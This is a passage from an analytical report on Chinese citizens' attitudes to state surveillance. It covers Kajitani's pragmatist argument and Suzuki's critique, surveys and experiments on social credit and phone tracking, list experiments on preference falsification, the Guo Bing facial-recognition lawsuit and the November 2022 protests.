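Oya contrasts the Japanese government's "agile governance" programme, which is meant to help public authorities improve the way they govern, with Chinese government, which he sees as taking the goals as given and improving the behaviour of the governed. In Kajitani's terms, the Japanese approach leaves room for meta-rationality and the Chinese approach does not. There may be no clear line between what people in China and the West want from surveillance, but they differ much more clearly in what they can do about it when they change their minds.

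### Suzuki's criticism and Kajitani's reply

Suzuki Ken reviewed the book in 2020 in the journal *Gendai Chugoku* (現代中国). This report relies on the summary of his criticism in Kajitani's 2021 reply, which may not do it justice because Kajitani was the person criticised. According to Kajitani, Suzuki concluded that the book approves of a dictatorship's drive to build a thorough surveillance state. A reader might understandably think so, even though the book condemns the camps in Xinjiang, because treating Chinese surveillance as one case of a worldwide problem makes the dictatorship begin to look normal.

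Kajitani's reply draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguishes two approaches to justice in *The Idea of Justice*. Followers of Kant or Rawls define just institutions in advance and judge a society by how closely it matches them. Sen prefers to compare actual conditions and ask whether they are improving, for example because a particular injustice has ended. Kajitani thinks Suzuki takes the first approach. China is so far from the benchmark that Suzuki refuses to recognise it as a partner for dialogue.

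Kajitani also draws on Hegel's idea of recognition, as the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath and the philosopher Ivan Boldyrev have applied it to economics. Most economists explain obedience to rules by rewards and penalties, but Herrmann-Pillath and Boldyrev argue that these work only because people recognise them as part of an institution. Drivers, for instance, respond differently to a parking fine than to a stranger demanding the same sum, because they recognise the authority behind the fine.

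Kajitani argues that China's pandemic controls rested on mutual recognition and the institutions that had grown out of it, and were not simply forced on people by a dictatorship. As evidence, he observes that nobody in Japan or the West was calling for the same policy, however effective it had proved. In his view, a society also had to recognise the policy as acceptable, even if it was medically correct and brought the greatest happiness to the greatest number.

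This changes the original explanation substantially. If benefits alone produced acceptance, other countries should have wanted the Chinese system once they saw the results. Kajitani now needs something specific to each society to explain why they did not, which again makes China and the West look more different.

What happened in China is also doubtful evidence of mutual recognition. In Kajitani's account, people who make or respond to demands for recognition may accept an institution or try to change it. But the same article reports that the authorities punished or detained people who spoke out about the outbreak in Wuhan. When people who ask for change are punished or detained, everyone else's obedience is poor evidence of recognition. Many Chinese people probably did think the quarantine was legitimate, and it would have been hard to enforce if they hadn't. But nobody can tell how many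 did, and a legitimate quarantine would not make the rest of the surveillance system legitimate. The lack of foreign imitators doesn't show what people in China thought either.

Sen's approach does not clearly favour Kajitani over Suzuki. Someone who compares actual conditions can still ask whether they are improving for Uyghurs or citizen journalists, and condemn the government if they are getting worse. Kajitani's defence of dialogue is more convincing. He believes that societies with different values can reach universal norms only by dealing with one another, and agreeing with him does not require believing that Chinese citizens have consented to their government's surveillance.

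### Experiment and experience

Kajitani still needed a reason to object to surveillance that works. The usual objection to paternalism is that officials are no wiser than the people they interfere with, but Oya thinks it would be reckless to rely on that objection as AI improves. He has high blood pressure, and imagines a vending machine that takes this into account and does not offer him salty soup. That may well be the right choice, and he may live longer.

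An appeal to human rights did not satisfy Kajitani either, because he thought the idea too abstract for most Japanese to feel strongly about. That left the pragmatist argument about learning from mistakes, and Uno explained to him how it could work for a whole society. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so small groups try different things on their own responsibility. They share the results, and others copy what succeeds. Change is slow, but if one plan fails, people have others to turn to.

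In the restaurant example, one town might require a health code, another might limit the number of tables, and a third might rely on open windows. Residents could then compare infections, lost business and how unpleasant it is to be turned away, which they couldn't do if every town used the same code from the start.

Uno gives the real example of Ama, a town on one of the Oki islands in western Japan. Like many rural areas, Ama was in decline, so it brought in young people from outside and used their ideas to revive the community. Ama had been influenced by the hot spring resort of Yufuin, and other municipalities now want to follow Ama. Kajitani adds that Taiwan's experience of SARS in 2003 and South Korea's of MERS in 2015 reportedly helped both countries deal with COVID.

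Kajitani admits that experiments can do serious harm. The United States took a rather pragmatist approach to the epidemic, with different policies in different states, and more than 130,000 Americans had died by July 2020. Given those deaths, a Chinese reader might reasonably have preferred an algorithmic approach.

China also has its own tradition of experiment. Kajitani notes that the government often tests economic policies in a small area before extending them nationwide, and that small firms in Shenzhen constantly try new ideas, fail and try again. But on matters such as epidemics, Hong Kong or territorial disputes, he says, the whole society converges on a single view. Until around 2015, foreign scholars could do fieldwork fairly freely, even in the countryside. Since then, the authorities have detained some people for long periods merely for possessing unpublished documents. Uno wonders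 how China would change course without bloodshed if Xi's system stopped working. Kajitani thinks Chinese society has room for change through experiment, but he is pessimistic about such change under the present government.

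## What Chinese citizens say and do about surveillance

Kajitani's opinion data come from a Gallup International poll on giving up rights to stop the virus. He uses the poll to compare Japan with the West and reports no Chinese figure. Evidence that Chinese citizens accept surveillance, and why, therefore has to come from researchers who asked them.

### Approval in surveys

The best-known figures come from Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Freie Universität Berlin. Between February and April 2018 she surveyed 2,209 people aged 14 to 65, a sample that matched China's online population by age, gender and region. Her results appear in *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a commentary for MERICS, a German research institute on China. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, and half of all respondents approved strongly. Nineteen per cent were neutral, and 1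 per cent disapproved.

More than 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, but only 7 per cent knew they belonged to a local government one. Even in places with a government pilot, only 11 per cent knew they were part of it. Most respondents were therefore judging something close to a loyalty programme, which they had joined voluntarily and which had probably never punished them.

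Kostka's results support the claim that people approve because they benefit. Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated city dwellers, and she points out that these city dwellers have the most access to deposit-free rentals and quick hotel check-ins. In *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (Good Authority, 2019), she reports that 76 per cent saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. They worried more about being cheated by other people than about being watched by the state, and they also hoped that social credit would expose swindlers and polluting firms. Fifty-nine per cent wanted the central government to run a national system, and fewer than 2 per cent wanted private companies to do it.

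Another survey from 2018 was not limited to internet users. Researchers chose 50 of China's 2,855 counties, selected small squares of land within them and picked homes there at random. Of the people they questioned, 82.2 per cent said they supported camera surveillance, 61.1 per cent supported the monitoring of e-mail and the internet, and just over 53 per cent supported collecting intelligence on everyone in the country. Support was higher among people who valued social stability and were satisfied with the government.

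### What happens when people learn about repression

People may approve of a system because they have heard only good things about it. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested this in 2019 with 750 students at three leading universities. One group read about the social credit system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

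*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, reports that average support was 7.5 out of 10 and that learning about the political use lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points. The example was realistic, since at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners and protesters into their schemes. Learning about the drunk driver did not raise support, perhaps because the students already knew the official case for the system. Of 646 state media reports that the researchers read, only 2.8 per cent were negative, and only one sentence in all of them mentioned political repression.

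Support for surveillance also depends on what kind of behaviour officials monitor. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, showed 1,600 people either a Chinese or a Western account of the system. The Western account lowered support only among people who learned that the system monitored social behaviour. People seem to find it easier to justify monitoring unpaid debts than social behaviour.

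The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025). They ran the same online experiment twice in March and April 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 people, most of them under 40. All participants read that surveillance helped catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens' daily lives, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples came from Chinese state media and included the use of health codes against bank depositors. Participants then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

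| Measure | Average support | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential compounds | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

On this scale 2 means "oppose" and 3 means "support", so people clearly backed the cameras and on balance opposed the analysis of phone use. Chen and Zhan had described the phone analysis as collecting WeChat conversations, search terms and purchases on the shopping site Taobao to monitor citizens' behaviour. This fits poorly with Kajitani and Takaguchi's account, because many people who gladly use WeChat and Taobao object when the state uses the same records to watch them.

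People who worried about their personal safety supported cameras more than others did, but supported the analysis of phone use less. By contrast, police officers whom Chen and Zhan interviewed in a southern city in 2022 preferred location tracking to other tools because it was accurate and they could get the data with permission from the city authorities, whereas they needed provincial approval for WeChat data.

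A larger experiment in June and July 2023 suggests that people judge surveillance more leniently in their own lives than in an imagined case. Its 4,507 participants read a story about an ordinary person called Xiao Zhang. In some versions the state watched Xiao Zhang in particular, in others it watched everyone, and the control version did not mention surveillance. Reading about surveillance made people feel slightly more anger, fear and similar emotions, but it reduced their feelings of security and happiness by more. Their attitudes also worsened, much more when they imagined themselves in Xiao Zhang's place than when they answered about real government policy. They may have thought it unwise to criticise the real policy, or they may have talked themselves into accepting something they could not change. The results would look the same in either case.

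Information can also move opinion in the government's favour. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people short videos about a proposed Public Security Law. In the control group, about 11 per cent were willing to send the government critical feedback. Critical videos raised that share by 6.6 percentage points, and nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8 points. The law is not the same as surveillance, but the result makes it hard to treat approval in a censored country as a settled preference.

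### Are people telling the truth?

All these respondents live under a government that punishes some of its critics. Kostka doubted that hers had falsified their views, because people she interviewed in depth were just as positive. But the interviews are weak evidence of candor, since someone who is careful in an anonymous questionnaire is likely to be at least as careful with an interviewer.

Researchers can estimate preference falsification with a list experiment. Suppose they want to know how many people support cameras on their street, and divide 2,000 people at random into two equal groups:

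1. People in the control group see three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", "I enjoy football" and "I prefer trains to planes". They say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.5.
2. People in the other group see the same statements and a fourth, "I support cameras on my street". Their average is 2.1.
3. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the difference of 0.6 comes from the fourth statement. About 60 per cent of people agree with it.
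4. If 80 per cent say yes to a direct question, the gap of 20 points is the estimate of falsification.

The method protects people because nobody can tell from a reply of "two" which statements they agree with. It doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all four or none, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

Chinese citizens express very high support for their government when asked directly. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites surveys in which 94.6 per cent of people trusted the national government and 93 per cent were satisfied with it. Two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, compared direct questions with lists, where people say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Well over 90 per cent said directly that they supported Xi's leadership, but the estimate from the lists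 was 65 to 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was 85 to 89 per cent with direct questions and just over 50 per cent with lists. The list results also suggested that nearly 40 per cent of people stayed away from protests because they feared repression, whereas only about 8 per cent of those who would not protest gave that reason openly.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A list experiment in a 2012–2013 face-to-face survey found little or no falsification, and another study found between 5 and 14 points. The 2020 lists may still overstate support, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust an online questionnaire to keep their answers private. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) judges that Chinese citizens express extremely high support for the regime but probably exaggerate it.

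These questions were about the Party and its leaders, so the same correction may not apply to surveillance. As a rough illustration, if people had overstated their support by 25 points in the 2018 household survey, most would still favour cameras (57 per cent), but only 36 per cent would support monitoring the internet and 28 per cent would support collecting intelligence on everyone.

This problem affects the experiments less than the surveys, because both groups in an experiment have reason to be careful, so comparing them removes much of the distortion. Chen and Zhan also checked whether people skipped sensitive questions more often than neutral ones, and allowing for this did not change their results. The check detects people who avoid answering, but not people who lie. Reading about repression might also make people more cautious, in which case support would have fallen more than measured.

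### Indispensable, with misgivings

Ollier-Malaterre's *Living with digital surveillance in China* (2024) draws on interviews she conducted in 2019. According to her article in The Conversation, *Digital surveillance is omnipresent in China. Here's how citizens are coping*, she held 58 semi-structured interviews with people in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu, whom colleagues at three universities helped her find. Many told her that surveillance was indispensable for solving China's problems. They spoke with anguish about their country's moral shortcomings, and saw the government and technology as forces that could civilise it. This resembles what Kostka found about trust, and it adds to the idea of a bargain, since some people want surveillance because they think their fellow citizens need to behave better.

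Yet Ollier-Malaterre also heard misgivings and objections, and noticed that people used mental tactics to distance themselves from surveillance, such as believing that the state is watching somebody else. She concludes that living with surveillance weighs on people mentally and emotionally. People who were simply happy with it would not need such tactics. The misgivings are more striking because her sample was largely educated city residents, the kind of people who approved most strongly in Kostka's survey.

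Others see no point in worrying. Most people in Kostka's survey were convinced the intelligence services could get their data anyway, according to *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. They were hardly concerned that the government might misuse social credit data, although much of the population still values privacy highly. People who think the state already has all their data have little to lose by approving of another database.

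### A lawsuit and a wave of protests

Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, objected to facial recognition. In 2019 he bought an annual pass to the city's safari park and gave his fingerprints for entry. That October the park told pass holders to register their faces or lose access, and he sued. In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan. The following April an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well.

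The case attracted wide attention in China and showed that a citizen could challenge surveillance in public and win, though Guo won on narrow grounds. He sued a business over the terms of a contract, and the courts did not rule against facial recognition in general. A resident who objected to police cameras had no comparable contract to enforce. One lawsuit is not evidence of what most people thought, but Guo's conduct fits the experiments in one respect. He had accepted one kind of scan, and objected when the park demanded a more intrusive one for the same visit.

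The protests of November 2022 targeted the state. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed the restrictions had hampered escape and rescue. Officials denied this. Two days later, mourners gathered in Shanghai on a street named after Urumqi. Crowds followed in Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and on many university campuses. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship without writing anything a censor could object to. Most wanted an end to lockdowns and constant testing, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down.

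This was the same pandemic system that had seemed to win people over in 2020. By late 2022 the virus was spreading despite the controls, and people were still losing income and being confined. Their anger supports the claim that acceptance depends on benefits. It also shows that people had put up with the system for nearly three years without consenting to it permanently. On 7 December the government dropped the health code requirement for most public places.

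The protesters were a tiny part of the population, and most were not demonstrating against surveillance as such. But turnout is a poor measure of discontent when the police can find those who attend. Some participants in Beijing reported calls from officers who knew that their phones had been near a protest. Xu (2023) finds that digital surveillance suppresses political participation, and argues that it can expand quickly without much resistance because people barely notice it. Evidence published in August 2026 indicates that pervasive monitoring also makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

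### Happy, resigned or uninformed

Surveys, experiments and interviews show that many Chinese people see value in surveillance, especially in cameras and in systems that expose dishonest businesses. The findings differ on who supports it most. Educated city dwellers were the keenest on social credit in 2018, but in Chen and Zhan's 2023 samples, people with more education and urban residents were less willing than others to accept phone tracking. The pandemic may have changed their minds, or they may always have viewed credit scores and phone tracking differently. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that party members were less supportive of social credit than other people, and Chen and Zhan found them less supportive of cameras. Both findings suggest that people close to the state may have more reason to fear its scrutiny.

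Many people are uninformed. Liza Lin says in *The age of state surveillance*, a China Project interview about the book she wrote with Josh Chin, that people outside Xinjiang are "pretty much oblivious" to what happens there, which she blames on censorship and propaganda. But ignorance explains only part of the approval. Students who learned that social credit could punish critics still rated it about 6.6 out of 10, and people who read about repression still supported street cameras. However, a paragraph in a questionnaire informs people much less than years of open reporting would.

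"Happy" reasonably describes how many people feel about street cameras and Sesame Credit, but "resigned" is a better description of attitudes to the state's use of phone data. People on balance oppose it, but many assume they cannot prevent it, and they keep using their phones because ordinary life in a Chinese city is very difficult without them.
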